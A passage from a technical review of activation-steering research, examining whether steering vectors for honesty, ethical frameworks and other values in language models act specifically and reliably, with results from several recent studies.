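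Two experiments then distinguished failures to find the relation from failures to apply it. In the first, the researchers changed only the text of the prompt, replacing the opening pair of each failed analogy with a pair from a successful analogy about the same relation. This corrected up to 38.4% of the failures, which suggests that in those cases the model had not extracted the relation from the original pair.

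In most of the remaining cases, the model presumably had the relation but did not apply it to the new item. The researchers replaced the activation at the word "as" with the activation at the second item, such as "Jane Austen".

| Model | Failures corrected by a better first pair | Remaining failures corrected by moving the activation | All failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
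| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

The gains from moving activations are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from the best combination of layers for each model. Still, the researchers only copied information already in the network from one place to another, where it began to have an effect. Each analogy supplied its own activation, so the repair also differed from case to case.

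Lee, Song and colleagues also had models match an original short story to one of two others, one with a matching plot and a decoy with similar words. At each layer, they counted pairs of tokens from two stories that were each other's closest match, much like the one-to-one correspondences in Gentner's theory. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". The original story had more such matches with the right story than with the decoy when the model chose correctly, but fewer in most layers when it chose wrongly. This alignment is a pattern across many tokens. Adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so it could change the pattern only through what later layers do.

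### Consequences for values

If values work like these relations, the vector that represents a value may differ from the one that steers behavior. A researcher could find attention heads that represent honesty similarly in interviews, tax returns and fiction, add their direction to the model and see little change. Another could find a vector that strongly affects how honestly the model answers, then discover that much of the vector encodes the prompt format. The vectors of Panickssery and colleagues may have this second problem, because they come from the answer letters of two-option questions, and function vectors carried much of the format on multiple-choice prompts. Their sycophancy vector did affect an open-ended reply about eating only dessert, so such vectors can transfer to some extent. Building a sycophancy vector from open-ended replies and comparing its effects with those of the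 original would show how much depends on the format.

The weakness of concept vectors may matter less for values than for antonyms. When someone asks about a bad haircut, the question already involves honesty and kindness, so a vector that shifts the response towards honesty may be enough. A prompt that raises no question of honesty would be harder, because the vector would have to introduce the value, which function vectors did well and concept vectors did badly.

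On the third view, fixed vectors should work best when the network can already do the right computation and the vector only has to trigger it. They should do worse when the right change depends on who holds which role. Suppose a vector is meant to make a model loyal to its client, and the model is negotiating for Anna against Ben. The same vector is added at every token position, so it cannot specify that Anna is the client, and later layers would have to get that from the prompt. If they do, the steered model should side with Ben when the prompt makes him the client. If the vector only makes replies warmer or more accommodating, the model may concede to whichever party is speaking.

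## Whether a value vector pushes every input the same way

An honesty vector that raises a model's average honesty score over 500 questions may improve every answer a little, or it may improve most answers a lot and make the rest worse. If honesty is a direction, the vector should raise the score on every question by a similar amount. On the sceptical view, it should raise the score on questions that resemble the examples used to build it and may lower the score on others. On the third view, it should work only where later layers adapt its effect to the question.

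### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early steering papers mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of model-written questions that test other models' behaviour and personality. One dataset offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B, and counts taking the 10 dollars as a sign of impatience. Others ask whether the model would make a certain statement, and either "Yes" or "No" can show the trait being tested. For example, a model willing to manipulate people should answer "No" when the statement is a promise to be open about its motives.

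Tan and colleagues built a vector for each dataset by contrastive activation addition and tested it on held-out questions in two models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For each question they computed

m = logit(answer that shows the trait) − logit(other answer)

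They repeated this with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability. A question with a negative slope is an anti-steerable input, because adding the vector moves the model away from the trait.

Every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including some negative ones. Most slopes clustered around a single positive value in datasets where steering worked well, such as one of the corrigibility datasets. In datasets where it worked badly, such as impatience, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. Nearly half the inputs in many of these datasets were anti-steerable, meaning their slopes were negative.

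The position or wording of the answer explained much of this variation in some datasets. Tan and colleagues had randomised which option showed the trait, so the vectors should not have encoded the difference between A and B or between "Yes" and "No". Even so, some vectors worked much better when the trait answer was B, and others when it was A. Vectors also tended to work better when the trait answer was "Yes". Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which affects m with and without steering and so cancels out of the change in m. In other datasets, answer format explained little of the variation, most of which remains unexplained.

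A vector that favours one answer letter can push half the inputs the wrong way. If it raises the logit of A relative to B by the same amount, δ, on every question, then m rises by δ when A shows the trait and falls by δ when B does. In a balanced dataset, the average effect is zero and half the inputs are anti-steerable. A vector can therefore raise m on average only if its effect on the letters depends on the question. If that effect has a part c that follows the trait and a part b that always favours A, m changes by c + b when A shows the trait and by c − b when B does. With c = 0.5 and b = 0.8, these changes are 1.3 and −0.3. The average is 0.5, but the vector lowers m on every question where B shows the trait.

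This is evidence against the simplest account of steering, in which the vector itself encodes the answer. When steering works on these datasets, later layers must be combining the vector with the content of the question, much as they do when a function vector makes a model produce an antonym. A preference for one token may be outweighing that computation in cases where steering only partly works.

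### When the instructions change

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors still work when the prompt changes. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation. In some tests the two messages conflicted. The questions kept the same format, so this was a fairly mild test of transfer.

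The vectors mostly still worked under the new prompts. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. It also tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, although this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the gap in behaviour and the success of transfer). This is a concern for safety, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

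Datasets that were more steerable in one model tended to be more steerable in the other, with a correlation of 0.77 under the original prompt. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the same direction works everywhere. They point out that success on familiar inputs is weak evidence for this, because any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region.

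### The same questions, different vectors

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better training prompts make steering more reliable. It used 36 datasets from the same collection, again with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and built each vector from 250 questions. The seven prompt types were all the combinations of one or more of three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

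No type was clearly best. With a coefficient of 1, steering lowered m on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. This share counts only the sign of the change, so a drop of 0.01 counts as much as a drop of 3. A share near 50% may therefore mean that a vector did almost nothing, rather than that it strongly backfired on half the questions. However, Tan and colleagues found separate clusters, which suggests that backfiring explains at least some of the drops.

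Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Two random vectors in this model's 4,096 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the least similar vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions. Some of this difference is expected, because the activation comes from the answer token when the prompt includes the answer, and otherwise from the token before it, where the model is still selecting an answer.

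Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the success of vectors built from different prompt types was highly correlated across datasets, often above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker across individual questions, where vectors from prompts with only worked examples were often negatively correlated with the others. So two vectors for the same behaviour can have similar average effects but help on different questions. The thesis interprets them as different linear approximations to one nonlinear representation of the behaviour. They could also reflect different features of the training prompts, as the sceptical view predicts. Vectors from prompts with filled-in answers may have had an advantage, because Braun tested every vector on prompts in the same multiple-choice format.

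### Directional agreement and separability

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will steer. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the difference for each pair, dᵢ, and the steering vector v:

directional agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, v)

Separability measures how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along v. One projects all of them onto the line through the two averages and computes

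d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

The two groups did not overlap on this line in the most steerable datasets, but they overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones. Higher agreement and higher separability were each associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

Directional agreement is close to offset concentration, the average cosine between the offsets of one relation. If all n differences are equally long, then

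(directional agreement)² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × offset concentration

With 250 pairs, agreement is therefore almost exactly the square root of concentration. In Braun's thesis, the differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The steering vector is shorter because differences that point in different directions cancel when averaged. If the differences are equally long, these ratios imply an agreement of about 0.5 and a concentration of about 0.25 in the best datasets, and an agreement below 0.25 and a concentration below 0.06 in the worst. The lengths varied little relative to their average, and about equally in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Steering therefore fails mostly because the differences point in different directions, rather than because some inputs need a larger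 push.

A concentration of 0.25 would not be impressive for word vectors, because Fournier and colleagues found 0.26 for pairs they had deliberately mismatched. The two kinds of space are not strictly comparable, but in both, a wide gap between the groups can make the differences point in similar directions however the items are paired.

The thesis appears to contain an example. When the prompts included an instruction but no filled-in answer, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs usually gave nearly the same vector as 500 pairs, with a cosine above 0.95. But these vectors steered no better than the others. Every positive prompt began with encouragement and every negative one with discouragement, so the differences may have agreed just because they all contained the difference between the two instructions. Agreement can therefore predict which datasets are steerable within one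 prompt type without predicting which prompt type steers best.

Braun's thesis also measured separability along directions chosen by two standard classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Linear discriminant analysis separated the two groups without overlap even in a poorly steerable dataset. This is little evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly and that averaging merely finds the wrong direction, because the test used the same 1,000 activations as the training. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

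### What shuffled pairs would add

Recomputing directional agreement with shuffled pairs would show how much of it depends on correct pairing. But agreement could fall simply because the two versions of a question share nearly all their words. These words cancel only in a correct pair, so agreement would fall even with a vector for "A rather than B". A careful control would therefore also shuffle answers among closely similar questions.

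No published steering study appears to have run such a control, but a 2026 result comes close. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several predictors of steerability in six newer models, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor overall was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

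This formula ignores the pairing. It also determines roughly what directional agreement would be after shuffling. A shuffled difference equals v plus the independent scatter of one positive and one negative example, so its squared length is about ‖v‖² plus the two variances. Its average cosine with v is then about

√(SNR / (1 + SNR))

Shuffled agreement rises with SNR, so the two measures rank datasets in nearly the same order. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with steerability, across all combinations of dataset and layer.

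| Model | SNR, which ignores pairing | Directional agreement, which uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Knowing which positive example belongs with which negative one improves the correlation by only 0.01 to 0.05. On Pearson correlations, SNR did better than directional agreement in five of the six models. So steering works best where the two groups of activations are far apart relative to their spread, and the relation within each pair adds little to the prediction. The sceptical view predicts this result. Directional agreement is therefore poor evidence that values are directions, though the result doesn't refute that view, since a true honesty direction would also separate the groups.

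Bhattarai and Alhanai argue that SNR predicts steering because it indicates how well the average difference has recovered a feature's true direction. In artificial data where they knew the true direction, SNR had a correlation of 0.91 with how well it was recovered. But the target was the only feature in those data whose typical strength differed between the positive and negative examples. A real dataset may contain a second difference, such as answer length, and a high SNR cannot show which of the two the vector has recovered.

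### Two answer options or free text

All these studies score steering by comparing the logits of only two tokens. A vector can therefore score well even if it doesn't make the model produce the right answer, a problem shared by analogy tests that supply a short list of answers. Suppose the trait answer and its rival have logits of 5 and 6 without the vector, and 1 and 0 with it. The score m rises from −1 to 1, which counts as a success. But if an irrelevant token now has a logit of 8, the model will no longer give either answer.

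The effect of steering also depends on how the answer options are labeled. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. The steering vectors' average advantage, in standard deviations across question pairs, was 4.94 with the original way of encoding the answers, 5.49 with direct answers and 4.71 with opaque ones. The advantage was zero when the encoding was reversed. A researcher who used only the original format would have seen a large and apparently reliable effect.

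Free text is a harder test of steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the user's request scores zero.

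| Method | Average steering score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Retraining the model's weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each vector and concept, so a poor choice of strength probably doesn't explain the mean-difference vector's low score. Stronger steering consistently made the models worse at following the instruction. Prompting scored much higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the mean-difference vector scored about the same on both.

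The same mean-difference vectors were the best of all methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so detection required little more than vocabulary. The probes scored 0.940 at detection but were almost useless for steering, so detecting a concept is evidently much easier than controlling it.

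AxBench does not test values, and its data put the mean-difference method at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones, usually in reply to different instructions. The vector for a bridge therefore also contains some of the difference between the two models' styles, which matched pairs would have cancelled. Still, a researcher can prompt a model to be more honest, and few studies of value vectors show that steering works better than prompting.

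### Variation between models

Tan and colleagues found in two models that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and the related task vectors on 11 word tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families. In 20% of combinations of model and task, function vectors with standard settings recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the same model reached with five examples in its prompt. An extensive search for better settings raised this share to 52%, and task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations.

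The relevant attention heads also varied between models. Ten heads had been enough for GPT-J, but a function vector for capital cities in one Mistral model had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the total. Da Silva and colleagues did not test mean-difference vectors for values, so their results don't contradict those of Tan and colleagues. The same datasets can also be the easiest to steer in two models even when steering shifts one model much more than the other.

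For simpler targets, part of the variation is predictable. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's final output step to its intermediate activations and counted how often the right answer already ranked first. Across 24 pairs of categories, this count predicted the effect of steering with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In one small model, facts could be steered only in late layers, where the answers had become readable in this way, and steering at a middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect. But in these experiments the vector always had to promote the same token, such as the name of one continent. A vector that always pushes towards one token suits that task but fails when option A shows the trait in one question and option B shows it in the next.

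Some vectors from newer models look more consistent than those of Braun and colleagues. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines whether a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for three of four cues planted in the prompt had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, even though they came from different layers. The fourth was unrelated to them. When the researchers rebuilt the vectors for the different cues at one shared middle layer, the average cosine was 0.88. Similar vectors can still affect individual inputs differently. Neither this comparison nor Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlations show whether newer models have fewer anti-steerable inputs than Llama 2.

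## Whether a vector controls its named value or what it shares with rivals

A vector for Kantian ethics could raise a model's Kantian score on every question without containing anything specifically Kantian. It might make the model reason more about morality in general, so its answers would mention duties and principles more often. A vector for utilitarianism might raise the Kantian score just as much, but a researcher who tests only the Kantian vector would miss this.

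### Why beating a random vector is not enough

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with no steering, or with a random vector of the same length. Either comparison can show that the vector changes behaviour, but not that the change comes from the concept the vector is named after. Suppose a Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.30, and 0.28 of that comes from a general push towards moral reasoning. A random vector lacks this push and leaves the score roughly unchanged, so the whole 0.30 looks like an effect of Kantian ethics. If a utilitarian vector, which shares the push, raises the Kantian score by 0.28, then only 0.02 of the Kantian vector's effect depends on having built it for Kantian rather than utilitarian ethics.

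Outperforming a random vector is also a very easy test to pass. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. The real vectors significantly changed between a third and a half of the behaviours they were not meant to affect, typically by 0.20 to 0.25. A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. A vector for initiative and a vector for depth of explanation could therefore both outperform a random vector just by making replies more elaborate.

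### A test with two ethical frameworks

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose a stricter comparison called the competing-target test, which uses a rival's vector as the control. They applied it to two theories of what makes an act right: Kantian deontology, which looks to the rule behind the act, and act utilitarianism, which looks to how much welfare results. The two frameworks often agree on what to do. Both may forbid deceiving a friend, deontology because deception treats the friend merely as a means and utilitarianism because the lie would reduce overall welfare. They differ in how the reason supports the decision, so a framework is a relation in Gentner's sense.

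The test has three steps.

1. Build a vector for each framework from the same dilemmas and by the same recipe, contrasting a prompt that names and defines the framework with one that just asks for a decision and reasons.
2. Add each vector while the model answers new dilemmas, and score every answer for both frameworks.
3. Compare the two vectors on the same score.

The result is the vector's specificity. For the Kantian vector,

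specificity = Kantian score with the Kantian vector − Kantian score with the utilitarian vector

Xu and Sun report the average of this figure and its utilitarian counterpart. If the Kantian vector pushed more strongly towards moral reasoning in general than the utilitarian vector did, its measured specificity would be too high and the utilitarian vector's too low. Averaging the two would remove most of this error.

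A judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each answer up to two points on each of three criteria: using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. An answer that only named the framework earned nothing. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. Xu and Sun set a margin of 1/12, or half a point on one criterion, as the smallest specificity they considered useful. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a given size, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A pair of vectors counted as below the margin only if the upper 95% bound on its specificity was under 1/12 and a second statistical test gave the same result.

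The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B with vectors built in three ways: from the mean difference, the main direction of the paired differences, and the weights of a trained classifier. Applying each type of vector at two positive strengths gave six configurations per model. The vectors came from 64 dilemmas, and the main test used eight others.

Prompting easily separated the frameworks, with the Kantian and utilitarian instructions differing on the same score by an average of 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and on whether the instruction defined the framework or only named it. The vectors, however, moved both scores by about the same amount. All 18 configurations fell below the margin, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. Xu and Sun then repeated the test on 24 more dilemmas, using the mean-difference vectors at the higher strength. Over all 32 dilemmas, average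 specificity was about 0.02 in Llama, 0.01 in OLMo and zero in Qwen.

Matched vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 19% to 59% of cases at the lower strength and 5% to 31% at the higher one. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed it in the same way. In Qwen, most were identical to the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed it.

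In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy and scored 0.83 for both Kantianism and utilitarianism. When the prompt asked for Kantian reasoning, it made the same choice but argued that nobody could will falsifying evidence as a universal law, and it scored 1 for Kantianism and 0 for utilitarianism. Steering with either vector barely changed the unsteered answer, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

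Three configurations passed the usual checks on four practice dilemmas. They raised their target's score by about 0.1, beat random vectors and kept the text coherent. On the new dilemmas, however, their target scores fell slightly.

### The shared part and the separating part

Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a separating part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

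Swapping the Kantian vector for the utilitarian one changes only the sign of d. How much this matters depends on the length of d. If both vectors have length r and the cosine between them is c, then

‖v_K − v_U‖² = 2r²(1 − c)

Since d is half of that difference, its squared length is a quarter of this, and its share of each vector's squared length is

‖d‖² / r² = (1 − c) / 2

The cosines in the three models were between 0.85 and 0.90, so d accounted for only 5–8% of the squared length and s for the rest. Adding the "Kantian" vector therefore mostly adds something that the utilitarian vector also contains.

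To find out what s, the shared part, represents, Xu and Sun recorded how activations changed under other instructions. The shared part was more similar to the effect of asking for an ethical framework without naming one than to the effect of adding a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions. Three other ethical frameworks also shared it. The part shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective had a cosine of about 0.7 with s, so s is not specific to ethics. It seems to represent a request to answer from some named perspective.

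Steering with d alone, at the length it has in the data, produced only about a tenth of the effect of prompting. A random vector as long as the full framework vectors had about as much effect, because disturbances of that size lower the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Lengthening d raised its effect to between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's before the text became too incoherent or inaccurate, while comparable random vectors reached at most an eighth. However, a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, found no benefit from steering in one of the two directions along d, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

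Xu and Sun also computed the difference between the two prompted activations separately for each test dilemma and added that instead. The results were no better, so averaging over dilemmas does not explain why d is weak. They then replaced the activations at the last token of the neutral prompt, in every layer, with those from the Kantian or utilitarian prompt. This necessarily gave the model the same next-token probabilities as the prompted model, but in the full answers the replacement recovered at most 2% of the difference that prompting makes.

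Even a perfect copy of the prompted state at one token does not reproduce the framework, which supports the third view. The model therefore seems to keep using the instruction's tokens as it writes, and no single position summarises what they contribute.

### Tone vectors pass the same test

The test would be of little use if every steering vector failed it, so Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5. By the formula above, d makes up about 25–40% of each vector's squared length if the two are equally long. The table gives the average specificity of both pairs at natural strength and at twice that strength. The margin is 0.083.

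| Model | Frameworks, natural | Frameworks, doubled | Tones, natural | Tones, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

At double strength, the tone vectors passed in every model. Each moved answers towards its own tone and produced 25% to 40% of the effect of asking the model for that tone. The framework vectors reached the margin only in OLMo. Both lowered the utilitarian score there, the Kantian vector by more, and the text fell outside the quality limits.

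At natural strength, the framework pair still had a specificity close to zero, although the OLMo and Qwen data were too noisy to rule out 1/12. This is evidence that the vectors in the main test didn't look interchangeable just because they were too weak to do much. The highest dose in that test was only a sixth to a half of natural strength.

The table makes the contrast with tone look clearer than it is. The instructions used to build the tone vectors only named the tone, while those for the framework vectors included a definition. When Xu and Sun built framework vectors from names alone, specificity at natural strength was 0.03 in Llama, 0.12 in OLMo and 0.08 in Qwen, not far below that of the tone vectors, and they did not test this pair at double strength. Optimism and pessimism are also opposites, whereas Kantian and utilitarian ethics are two of many alternatives. The tone vectors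 may have passed because opposites are easy to separate, rather than because tone is an attribute and a framework is a relation. Testing a pair of opposed relational traits would help distinguish these explanations.

The study is also limited by its small sample of 32 dilemmas and its use of models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters. No human scored the answers. The two judge models agreed only weakly on the Kantian score, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 on the utilitarian score. Even so, both judges put the framework vectors they scored below the margin, and finding the identical answers did not require a judge.

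### A request for a category

The two framework instructions have a similar format and ask for a similar kind of answer, but they differ in how the answer should relate a reason to a verdict. The vectors kept mostly what the instructions had in common, as the sceptical view predicts when positive examples look alike. This shared part resembled a request for an unnamed framework more than it resembled filler text, so wording and length alone don't explain the similarity. The vectors captured ethical frameworks, or perhaps perspectives, in general and very little about the particular framework named.

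Models may still represent rival values separately. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on five kinds of moral judgement in six models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, accuracy was 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. A probe trained on commonsense judgements did little better than chance on questions of justice, which suggests that the model has more than a single scale from good to bad. But later checks showed that the probes relied partly on the wording of the question templates. As in AxBench, detecting a concept would not imply being able to control it.

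*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) is an apparent counterexample. Yuan and colleagues extracted directions for utilitarian and deontological reasoning using a method designed to leave out what the two share, and they report reliable control over answers to everyday dilemmas. However, they counted an answer as utilitarian if it mentioned utilitarianism and not deontology, and their other main measure compared the probabilities of the two names after the words "From a". They also chose which parts of the network to edit partly by how closely those parts matched the first token of each name. An edit could score well on these measures by changing an answer's label without changing its argument. They also cite a supporting human evaluation, so the effect may go beyond labels, but scoring the answers with a rubric that ignores names would test this better.

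Other traits show the same mixing. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for autonomy, deference and three other traits in a model that could use tools or ask the user for help. All five mainly affected whether the model acted on its own. The autonomy vector increased independent tool use by about one standard deviation. At its best setting, the deference vector also increased it, by 0.8 standard deviations, and made the model ask the user less often. The example is not conclusive, because Yap defined deference partly as following instructions literally and not challenging them, which does not require asking questions. But a researcher who tested the deference vector only against random vectors would have found a large effect and might not have noticed that the autonomy vector had a similar one.

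The shared part can be even more general. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that prompts telling a model to love, hate or merely think about something changed its activations in similar ways, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.89.

### Isolating one value at a time

If a vector captures everything that differs between the responses in its contrastive pairs, better pairs should make it more specific. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 workplace values, such as innovation and confidentiality, in three models with 3.8 to 7 billion parameters. Most of its scenarios involve several values. A simple approach is to contrast a response that follows all the relevant values with one that violates them all, and use that pair for each value. But then the vectors for innovation and confidentiality share much of their data, and every pair also contrasts compliance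 with violation. With this approach, the average cosine similarity between vectors for different values was 0.91 to 0.94.

Mittal and colleagues also generated scenarios that each centred on a single value. The vectors from these scenarios still aligned with a common direction from violation to compliance, so the overlap did not come only from shared data.

Their alternative, value-isolating activation steering, compares two responses to the same scenario, one prompted with all the relevant values and the other with all but the target value. They kept a pair only if a judge model found that the first response followed the target value, the second did not, and both followed at least half of the other values. Only 384 to 803 of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model passed. The average absolute cosine between vectors fell to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.10 in Mistral-7B and 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

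Better isolation probably doesn't explain all of this. In Qwen, 384 pairs across 21 values average about 18 per value, and noise in such small samples pulls cosines towards zero even if the underlying directions overlap. Low overlap is also weak evidence of separate control. Ong and colleagues found that cosines between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another. Some effects were also asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

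Mittal and colleagues therefore tested control directly by dividing the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the change in the others. A vector that mainly affected its own value would score well above 1. The ratios were 0.45 in Phi, −0.14 in Mistral and −0.53 in Qwen, so steering towards a value made Mistral and Qwen slightly worse at following it. The measure is somewhat harsh, because random variation inflates the measured changes in the other values but tends to cancel out in the target's average. That cannot explain the negative results, though they may be partly due to chance, as there were 16 scenarios per value.

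The method still helped in practice when combined with a prompt that listed the relevant values.

| Model | Scenarios with every value followed, prompt only | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 60.5% | 72.6% |

The gains in Qwen and Mistral were not statistically significant. More importantly, these figures come from one vector averaged over the pairs for all 21 values. The benefit may therefore come from a general push towards compliance, which the method was meant to remove from the individual vectors.

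### Prompted and intrinsic values

Researchers can also avoid capturing a request in the vector by using responses the model gave without being asked to express the value. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared two vectors for each of ten values from Schwartz's theory of human values, such as power, security and benevolence. For the intrinsic vector, a model answered ordinary user questions with no instruction about values. For the prompted vector, a system message told it to prioritise the value. In both cases, another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers computed the mean-difference vector between the two groups.

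The two vectors for each value partly overlapped, so Han and colleagues also removed from each vector its component along the other. The table shows how much each version raised the target value's score in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

| Vector | Questionnaire, six-point scale | Free-form answers, scored 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
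| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap, the prompted vector kept most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect. So the prompted vector contains something outside the overlap that helps steer questionnaire answers. It has little advantage in free-form answers, where a model cannot just choose the option that fits the value.

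Much of what a prompted vector adds to its intrinsic counterpart is shared across values. When Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the prompted one, the ten differences had an average cosine of 0.48 with each other. They interpret the common direction as general compliance with instructions. Adding it also made the model follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, a task unrelated to these values. Their method may explain this. Every answer used to build a prompted vector came with an instruction to prioritise the value. Subtracting the answers that did not follow the instruction from those that did therefore largely cancels the request itself and leaves the difference in compliance.

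The prompted vectors also reflected the wording of the prompt more closely. Neurons associated only with the prompted version of security responded to words such as "warning" and "threat". For achievement, neurons associated only with the intrinsic version responded to mentions of personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even when the text didn't name the value. These descriptions come from an automated method, so they are only suggestive. But they fit the idea that a vector derived from instructions about a value captures the instructions' vocabulary, while one derived from ordinary conversation captures the situations in which the value matters.

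Vectors of this kind can separate some rival values. In a benchmark based on text adventure games, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering it towards benevolence reduced both. The effects would not have been opposite if both vectors only made the model more likely to express values in general. But power and benevolence conflict in Schwartz's theory, so this comparison is more like optimism against pessimism than Kantianism against utilitarianism. Benevolence and universalism would be harder to tell apart because both concern the welfare of others.

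## Whether value vectors preserve the relations among values

Xu and Sun's competing-target test compares two vectors at a time. It can show that two vectors do nearly the same thing, but not whether vectors that do different things differ in the way their values do. Judging that requires a theory of how values relate to one another, and psychology has one that predicts how close any two values in a set should be. If twenty value vectors, each built from its own examples, fall into roughly the predicted arrangement, they probably contain information about the values themselves.

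### The value circle

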